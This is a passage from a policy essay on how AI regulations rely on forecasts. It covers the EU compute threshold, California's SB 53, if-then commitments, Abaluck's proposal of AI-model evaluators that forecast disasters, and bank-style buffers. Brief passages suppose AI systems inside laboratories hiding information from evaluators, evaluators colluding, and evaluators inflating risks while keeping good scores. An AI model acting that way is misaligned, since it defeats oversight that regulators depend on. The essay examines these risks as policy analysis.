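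The standard remedy is to ask forecasters how likely the harm is if the government adopts a rule, and how likely it is if the government does not. Once the government decides, analysts score the answer that matches its decision and discard the other. This works for checking calibration, but the answers may not show what effect the rule has.

Suppose the danger is equally likely to be high or low, and a rule would halve the chance of harm in either case.

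| | Harm without the rule | Harm with the rule | Chance that the government adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High danger | 40% | 20% | 90% |
| Low danger | 4% | 2% | 10% |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who doesn't know whether the danger is high or low would give an 18 percent chance of harm if the government adopts the rule and an 8 percent chance if it does not. The rule seems to more than double the chance of harm because the government usually adopts it when the danger is high. An official who took the difference between the two forecasts to be the rule's effect would reject a rule that reduces harm.

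Governments can avoid this by leaving part of the decision to chance. For example, a regulator could introduce a reporting duty for randomly chosen companies first and compare them with the rest. A legislature cannot randomize a national ban, and random timing does not help if the harm is too rare to appear in either group.

Another way to test a rule is to compare places that have it with places that don't, but AI developers sell the same models in many countries. A strict European rule may change a product everywhere, so harm would fall just as much elsewhere and the rule would look useless. Places also choose their own rules, often because they face different dangers, so differences in harm may not be due to the rules. Even comparing harm before and after a rule takes effect could mislead, because people may already have changed their behaviour, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic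 before governments ordered them to.

The third remedy is to record, before the decision, what the forecaster expects with and without action, and to score the parts of the forecast that the action cannot affect. Bank supervisors use an unusually good version of this. When a forecast shows high risk, traders may sell the risky positions and avoid a loss that the model had correctly predicted. The Basel Committee therefore requires banks to count breaches twice, once using actual results and once using the results they would have had with the previous day's positions unchanged, and the higher count determines the zone.

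Banks can calculate this counterfactual because market prices show what yesterday's positions would be worth today, whether or not the bank still owns them. AI regulators have no such prices. They can check whether a weakness existed, whether attackers were trying to exploit it and whether the repair blocked them, but they have to estimate how much damage a successful attack would have done. Recording the counterfactual stops forecasters from changing their claims later, but they can still exaggerate the danger at the start if they expect somebody to act.

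### Correcting the rule

Once evidence of an error exists, somebody needs both the power and a reason to change the rule. A scheduled review sets a date for considering the evidence and ensures that someone hears it. It achieves little if officials can ignore the findings, as ministers did with the cod assessments. It achieves more if the resulting changes bind everyone, as they do under the Montreal Protocol. Reviewers of a rule against a rare harm also need to know in advance what they will examine besides whether the harm has happened, because it usually won't have.

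An expiry date is stronger because the rule ends unless legislators renew it. This is a good safeguard for emergency measures and for rules whose benefits should appear within a few years. When a rule is meant to prevent a rare catastrophe, however, an expiry date gives opponents the easy argument that nothing has happened, which is almost no evidence that the rule is unnecessary. Legislators could instead keep the duty to test advanced AI models but let the threshold that defines "advanced" expire after three years unless the agency publishes a new justification for it. The law would include a default in case the agency missed the deadline.

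An agency can adjust a threshold faster than a legislature can pass a new law, but its decisions are also easier to influence quietly, because a few companies with a great deal at stake supply most of the data and follow every change, while hardly anyone else does. A change of government can also influence these decisions, though more publicly. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that in 2023 US regulators tightened their method for identifying financial firms that could endanger the whole system, and that a 2026 proposal partly reversed this. Such a reversal might reflect new evidence or only new politics, and it is hard to tell which without a published standard of evidence.

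Agreeing on revisions in advance avoids some of this pressure because the response is set before anyone knows whom it will hurt. The Basel multiplier works this way, and Mehta proposes something similar for AI systems that companies use internally. Safeguards would become stricter as a system's computation, autonomy and reach increased, and a dangerous test result could tighten them at once. Regulators would review the reporting format at least once a year, with a faster procedure for new kinds of risk. Mehta offers no evidence yet that such clauses work for AI, and acknowledges that some of the proposal's weights are placeholders.

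This approach could repeat a problem at UBS, whose mortgage securities required little capital because the formula relied on their excellent credit rating. An AI system that scored low on reach would likewise face light safeguards, even if the score was wrong. Mehta partly guards against this by setting a minimum reach score for the most capable models. A regulator could also require some safeguards for every advanced model, whatever its score.

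Frequent revision can make it hard for developers to prepare, even when each change is sensible. If a developer needs a year to prepare for a new threshold and the agency changes it every year, the developer never finishes. The law can limit this problem by requiring notice and capping how far the threshold may move at once, with an exception for emergencies. A tighter cap makes planning easier but leaves a badly set threshold in force for longer.

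The most damaging failure may be revising rules in only one direction. Companies will bring evidence that a rule is too strict, and after an accident politicians will want to make it stricter. The Basel test reasonably allows for bad luck and sudden market changes, but a sympathetic supervisor could accept those excuses every time. The Basel Committee tried to prevent this by requiring the bank to prove its case and allowing excuses in the red zone only in extraordinary circumstances. Corrections can also go too far. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, found that banks' limits became too cautious again after the crisis, and *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* reports that breaches increased when volatility returned after 2021.

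The regulator could treat both directions alike by requiring equally strong evidence for tightening and for relaxing. In the earlier example, where the rule assumes a 10 percent chance of an incident each month, the regulator could run a second bet that the true figure is 3 percent. Each month without an incident would multiply that fortune by 0.97/0.9, and it would reach 20 after 40 months. Under the same standard of evidence, the rule could therefore tighten after seven bad months but relax only after more than three good years. The difference arises because, when incidents are rare, a month without one is much weaker evidence than a month with one, though companies would probably call this unfair. Emergency tightening needs its own expiry date, perhaps after six months, so that a hurried rule does not become permanent because nobody wants to be responsible for removing it.

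## Laws and proposals that act on forecasts

The European Commission has had good reason to change the AI Act's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. By July 2024, Inflection-2 was the only model available in the EU that had officially passed it, though *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists estimates that also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and a few others above it. By April 2025, about 30 models had passed it. A year later, tens more were about to, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

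### The dispute over 10^25

The count rises because companies keep spending more on training. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or five times the threshold. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, the biggest model of 2028 will use about 5,000 times the threshold, and a model trained with a thousandth of that compute will still come under rules meant for the most advanced systems.

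*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The 2025 count of 30 models did not prove them wrong, since 15 companies could easily produce that many, but 165 models probably would.

France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 but gave low priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This ranking is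 unfortunate, because better criteria would make the threshold matter less. In April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold. The amending law of July 2026 mainly concerned other parts of the Act, and in August the Commission gained the power to enforce a threshold based on 2023 technology.

More efficient training, by contrast, is a reason to lower the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow rate, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would need about 4 × 10^23 three years later. At the fast rate, it would need about 5 × 10^19, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, so that rate has surely not held throughout. But even the slow rate would make a fixed threshold obsolete within a few years.

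People who want to raise the threshold and people who want to lower it often disagree about what the rule should cover. A regulator who wants to cover only the leading companies should raise the threshold as the largest models grow, which at fourfold annual growth means a 64-fold increase over three years. Covering every model as capable as those of 2023 would instead require lowering it at least 27-fold over the same period. The two thresholds would differ by a factor of more than 1,700, and better forecasts would not settle which to use, because the choice depends on the rule's purpose.

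One compromise is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028 would use at least a tenth as much training compute as the largest, so the regulator's workload would stay steady. But a model that could help someone build a weapon could fall below the threshold when a rival trains a bigger one, even though it would be just as dangerous as before. Developers would also have to guess their competitors' plans to predict whether their next model would be covered.

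Some increases in capability need little or no extra training. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the computation used for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and for generating synthetic training data, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out. It does not count inference, the computation a model uses each time it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or tries many answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists training a small model to imitate a large one among the ways to get comparable capability from much less computation.

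### The code's forecasting duty and California's yearly review

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act must make a forecast. Under Measure 1.1, each signatory divides serious risks into tiers and estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions. In August 2025, METR published a template that companies can adapt, with a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

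The code makes modest and sensible use of forecasts. No duty begins or ends because of the estimated date, so an error does little harm, and a company that expects to reach a tier soon has a reason to prepare its safeguards. If ten companies each gave estimates for the code's four specified risks, they would produce about 40 dated forecasts by people with inside knowledge, more than any public source now offers. But the forecasts would overlap heavily, a company that defines its own tiers has some control over when it reaches them, and the public may see only a summary.

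The same code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) partly covers what the compute threshold leaves out. Signatories recognise that they should consider a model's surroundings when they assess its risks, including "the computing resources available at inference". But this applies only to models already classed as posing systemic risk, and a small model that reasons for a long time may never be classed that way.

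California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 with a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same number but left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted, while the California law explicitly counts it. Only two publicly available models had passed 10^26 FLOP by April 2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. California's threshold is ten times higher than Europe's, but if training compute grows fourfold a year, as many models will pass it only about 20 months later.

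The law's requirements also depend on the developer. A company with a model above the threshold and more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and meet further duties on assessing catastrophic risk. A university or small start-up that trained such a model would have lighter obligations. Companies can describe their compliance with both regimes in one document, and METR's later template marks which parts come from the California law.

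California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, but it doesn't have to publish a recommendation each year. California's arrangement is therefore better for noticing that a threshold is out of date and Europe's for correcting it, though a law could easily combine a yearly recommendation with the regulator's power to make the change.

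### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes a rule triggered by a measured capability. A developer promises in advance to have particular safeguards in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, and to delay development or release if those safeguards are missing. For instance, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that ordinary users cannot easily get that help from it. People who disagree about whether such a model will arrive in 2027 or 2040 can still agree on what should happen when it does.

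*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests as tripwires that avoid the need to predict when a threshold will be reached. This is mostly right, but a developer still needs a forecast to decide when to start building safeguards. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 167 hours and the safeguards take six months to build. If horizons double every 131 days, the developer must start when its models reach about 63 hours. If they double every 89 days, it must start at about 40. If it waits until its models reach the dangerous level, the safeguards will be six months late unless it pauses development while building them.

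The promise to stop has been the hardest part of if-then commitments to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the best-known set of these commitments, and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The motive is understandable, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But the policy again depends on a difficult estimate, since Anthropic must now judge how far ahead it is of rivals whose unreleased models it cannot examine.

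OpenAI's conduct with GPT-6 Astra is more encouraging. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It formally placed the model at that level on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Only a small group of testers was to get the model's full hacking ability, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

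OpenAI acted while it was still unsure of the danger, which is safer than waiting for a test to prove it. Yet it began releasing Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning, so reaching the top level led to restrictions and a short delay. Whether those restrictions were adequate is a separate question from whether OpenAI kept its commitment. Two companies are too few to show how developers generally behave when they near a threshold. Mengesha and colleagues note that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a developer has crossed one.

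### Forecasts as the trigger

Jason Abaluck, an economist at Yale, thinks that waiting for a measured capability may mean waiting too long, because a test may measure the wrong thing or reveal the danger only after it has arrived. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, would use forecasts made by AI models as the trigger. The proposal works as follows:

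1. A government agency, or an outside body working for it, builds several "evaluators" from different companies' AI models.
2. The evaluators get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory.
3. Each evaluator separately forecasts the probability of specified disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, on the condition that the laboratory goes ahead with its plans.
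4. The agency combines these forecasts by a rule fixed in advance. If the result exceeds a set level, the laboratory must pause the development of new frontier models, and human auditors examine what it has been doing.
5. The laboratory can resume once the forecast danger of resuming has stayed lower for a fixed period.

The questions have to be as exact as a betting contract. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 for general use before June 2028 without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. The disaster is an incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029 and to which access to GPT-7 contributed substantially. The evaluators would run inside sealed computer systems so that an Anthropic model, for instance, could read OpenAI's code without passing any of it to Anthropic.

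The proposal is attractive because a set of AI models could update its forecast quickly, producing a new estimate after every training run, while superforecasters cannot reread a company's research notes every day. It would also inform outsiders' judgement with inside information, which almost every public forecast of AI lacks. Its criterion for ending a pause is better defined than those in most pause proposals.

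An error in a forecast might still be very hard to find. If a forecast led OpenAI to add safeguards to GPT-7, nobody could score it, because, as with other warnings that people heed, the response might have prevented the harm. If the forecast was far too high and led to a pause, the pause would prevent the safe release that might have revealed the error. Abaluck would therefore have the evaluators answer many questions that settle quickly, such as when a company will release its next model or how an unreleased model will score on a test. Their answers would reveal gross incompetence, but the 2022 tournament suggests that skill at such questions may not carry over to forecasting disasters.

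### Can AI models forecast well enough?

ForecastBench, created by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how well language models predict future events. Abaluck analyzed its data and found that the best models improved between 2024 and 2025–26, by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.013). They now seem comparable to the median public forecast, though still worse than superforecasters. The human forecasts all come from a single set of questions in July 2024, because nobody collected human answers to the later ones. Abaluck links the two periods through two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, that answered the same questions for a few months in 2025. The method is reasonable, but a new round with human forecasters would be much better evidence.

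The Brier score also distinguishes poorly between small probabilities. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster gives it q, the forecaster's average score is worse by (q − p)² than if they had answered p. Answering 10 percent when the true probability is 1 percent worsens the average score by only 0.0081. The gap between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 was about 0.015, nearly twice as large. An evaluator could therefore exaggerate risks of this size tenfold, trigger needless pauses, and still have a respectable score.

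There is some evidence that stronger models would exaggerate in this way. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked language models to forecast quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly stop growing. Some came from computer-generated games of Freeciv, in which rival empires expand and sometimes collapse. For each future value, the models gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th.

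More capable models forecast better over short periods but worse over the longest one. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which runs from −1 to +1, fell from 0.67 to −0.42 across 28 models. Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal with simulated epidemics (−0.62), but not with series that grew in a straight line before crashing (+0.61). It also appeared in real data on COVID-19, American house prices, hyperinflation and measles, but not in data on influenza, which rises less explosively.

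The stronger models recognised the growth but extended it too far. They raised the top of their forecast range and left the bottom about where it was, so they made enormous errors when the growth ended. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 received data from an early stretch of Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s. The model noted in its reasoning that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but its central forecasts were still roughly seven million times too high. Telling models what kind of data they were looking at removed the problem for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

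Yes-or-no questions do not show how well a model forecasts extreme outcomes. Suppose two models each give a 30 percent chance that an epidemic will exceed 1,000 cases a day, but one puts the plausible upper limit at 2,000 and the other at 200,000. If the true figure is 500, both get the same Brier score, although an official who had planned hospitals around the second forecast would have wasted a lot of money. In the Freeciv games, more capable models scored better on the yes-or-no questions (a correlation of +0.45) but worse on the full distributions.

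This matters for Abaluck's proposal because many measures of AI capability are growing exponentially, and nobody knows when that growth will slow. A question about whether at least a million people will die concerns the extreme top of a range. Using evaluators from several companies would make collusion harder, but it would not remove an error that appears across model families. The finding is not conclusive, since the evaluators would have far more information than a column of numbers, and human forecasters of AI have more often erred by expecting too little growth. If growth continues, the aggressive forecasts may be accurate. Anyone testing the evaluators should still ask them for whole distributions and include cases in which a rapid trend did not continue.

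### A missing threshold and a reason to hide

Abaluck considers a 10 percent chance of extinction within a year clearly unacceptable, but he does not say how much forecast risk should trigger a pause and leaves lower levels to separate analysis. The AI Futures Project's example cap would let a single company slightly exceed 10 percent in a year, so even people who favour such limits are far from agreeing on one. Abaluck also recognises that a forecast of what happens if a laboratory continues does not show what any particular intervention would achieve.

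How the agency combines several risks could matter as much as the threshold. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the highest single risk. If ten independent disasters each had a 4 percent chance, the headline figure would be 4 percent, although the chance of at least one disaster would be 34 percent. Using the highest figure can also cause false alarms. If random error independently pushed each of ten forecasts over the threshold in 2 percent of months, at least one would be over it in 18 percent of months.

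Laboratories would have a strong incentive to hide information, since a worrying research note could shut down their most valuable project. Abaluck proposes heavy penalties for wilful concealment, including criminal liability and loss of permission to train models, and regular audits of what the evaluators receive. These measures would probably deter a company from deleting files, but they would work less well against researchers who learn to discuss bad results in person and write less down. Such behaviour is hard to prove and would also make the laboratory less safe. Someone might also plant reassuring documents to influence the evaluators.

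AI systems inside the laboratory could also hide information from the evaluators. Abaluck doubts that anyone can entirely prevent this and proposes that evaluators allow for it in their forecasts. But an evaluator that treats missing information as a warning sign may penalise a company that only keeps poor records. For now, the proposal is best suited to a trial in which the forecasts lead only to an inspection, so that regulators can learn whether inside access helps before they use forecasts to halt a company's work.

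### Buffers modelled on bank regulation

Mehta's bank-style scheme, which tightens safeguards on companies' internal AI systems as the risk rises, relies mostly on present measurements but also includes a system for reporting warnings. Company staff, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous findings to a public coordinator, who would pass them to a group of specialists in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. Each group would have agreed beforehand what to do, so that a discovery at one company could protect the others in time.

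The main risk score multiplies three quantities:

compute at risk = training computation × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the score of the most autonomous or most widely connected system in the industry so far. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP, with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2, has a risk score of 10^25. If a competitor then builds a system twice as autonomous as any before it, the first model's autonomy score can fall to 0.25, which halves its risk score even though the model hasn't changed. If all systems become more autonomous together, their scores may not rise.

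Mehta adds two other measures. One is a robustness score for how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. The other counts the hours that experts have spent trying to break the model, weighted by their independence and access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers who can use only the public interface count as 200, while 1,000 hours by the company's own staff, who have full access but an independence weight of one half, count as 500. The weighting gives companies a reason to grant outsiders better access, but companies could also raise the total by adding cheap internal hours. Mehta wants to discount testing that repeats earlier work.

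One proposal would tighten safeguards across the industry when a total risk score was rising quickly, as some bank capital rules tighten during a credit boom. This needs no forecast of when a dangerous model will arrive, but it assumes that the chosen measures will keep tracking danger. In a fast-changing industry, they could stop doing so before there were enough incidents to check.

### Rules that need less forecasting

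Governments can also prepare their own response without deciding which danger is most likely, and Britain's experience is a good reason to do so. An influenza pandemic topped its official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. The current British risk assessment also excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an estimated chance below one in 100,000 a year, so it could easily omit a new kind of AI disaster.

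Capability-based planning starts from the capabilities a government may need, such as the power to make a company withdraw a model. Mengesha and colleagues chose four kinds of crisis: concentration of power, loss of control, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They used three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended, to generate eight scenarios for each kind. For every scenario, they asked whether each government capability would apply, could be ready in time, and had any substitute.

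The general ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. But when the researchers counted only actions that would stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions was decisive in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a deployed AI system. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated had no substitute, so a single gap could ruin the response. These results are only a demonstration, because the researchers covered 13 of 65 capabilities and at most two people rated each one.

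The method still relies partly on forecasting. Counting how many scenarios call for a capability gives every scenario the same weight, which is itself a judgement. Adding five more cyberattacks to the list would change the ranking. An American exercise had this problem because 12 of its 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism. Choosing the features in advance makes such a bias easier to see. The larger limitation is that a well-prepared government can still face a disaster that a rule for developers would have prevented.

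Another approach is to regulate large developers as companies instead of regulating each model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggesting that a company's duties could depend on how much it spends on AI research. Such rules can cover internal use, security and the handling of staff concerns, none of which depends on the exact size of one training run. Spending and revenue also appear in audited accounts. California's $500 million revenue test is a partial example of this approach.

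A regulator that covers only large developers has to assume that the worst dangers will come from them. That is plausible while the most capable models are very expensive to train, but large developers' advantage shrinks over time. If a dangerous training run costs $1 billion today and efficiency improves threefold a year, the same run will cost about $37 million in three years, which a company below any likely spending threshold could easily afford. Companies could also stay under a threshold by moving research into affiliates, which is why the California test includes affiliates' revenue, or by giving the research another name in their accounts.

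Monitoring after release relies least on forecasts, because regulators respond to what has already happened. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in some of them the office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed.

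This approach works well for common, limited harms, such as bad medical advice from a model, because the regulator can count complaints and require a correction. It works much less well when the first serious incident could be a catastrophe or when people have already downloaded the model. A regulator that relies on it alone is in effect forecasting that harm will start small, be noticed quickly and be reversible.

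### Comparing the rules

| Rule | What someone must forecast | Who can game it | How an error would show | How it gets corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | That training computation will keep tracking danger | Developers, through smaller imitations, heavy inference or under-reporting | A dangerous model below the line, or many ordinary ones above it | The Commission changes the number or classifies individual models |
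| California threshold | The same, and that large companies pose the greater risk | Developers, as in Europe, or through corporate structure | The same signs as in Europe | Officials recommend changes yearly, and the legislature votes |
| EU code's timelines | When a company will reach its next risk tier | The company, which defines and tests its own tiers | The tier arrives early, or the date passes without it | The company revises its framework |
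| If-then commitments | How fast capability will grow while safeguards are under construction | Developers, who choose the tests and can rewrite the promise | Real use reveals an ability that tests missed | The developer changes its policy, or a law fixes the terms |
| AI evaluators | The probability of each disaster | Developers and AI systems that hide information | Within months on routine questions, but rarely on disasters | The agency replaces evaluators or changes the trigger |
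| Bank-style buffers | That risk scores will keep tracking danger | Developers, through low reach scores or cheap testing hours | A serious incident involving a low-scoring system | Regulators review the measures yearly, or sooner in an emergency |
| Capability-based planning | Which kinds of crisis are possible | Officials and experts, through their choice of scenarios | An exercise or a crisis exposes a missing power | Planners add scenarios and repeat the exercise |
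| Regulation of large developers | That the main dangers will come from the biggest companies | Companies, by moving or relabelling spending | A small company builds a dangerous model | Legislators change the size test |
| Monitoring after release | That early harms will be visible and reversible | Developers who under-report, and attackers who hide | Quickly for common harms, too late for a catastrophe | Regulators demand changes or withdrawal |

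Developers can game nearly every rule in the table because they hold most of the information the rules depend on. Replacing a forecast with a measurement does not help much if the company being measured also supplies the result. Several civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, complained in their November 2026 letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results for itself. The AI Office can already evaluate a model itself when a company's answers are insufficient, but it needs enough skilled staff and computing power to do so before a newer model replaces that one.
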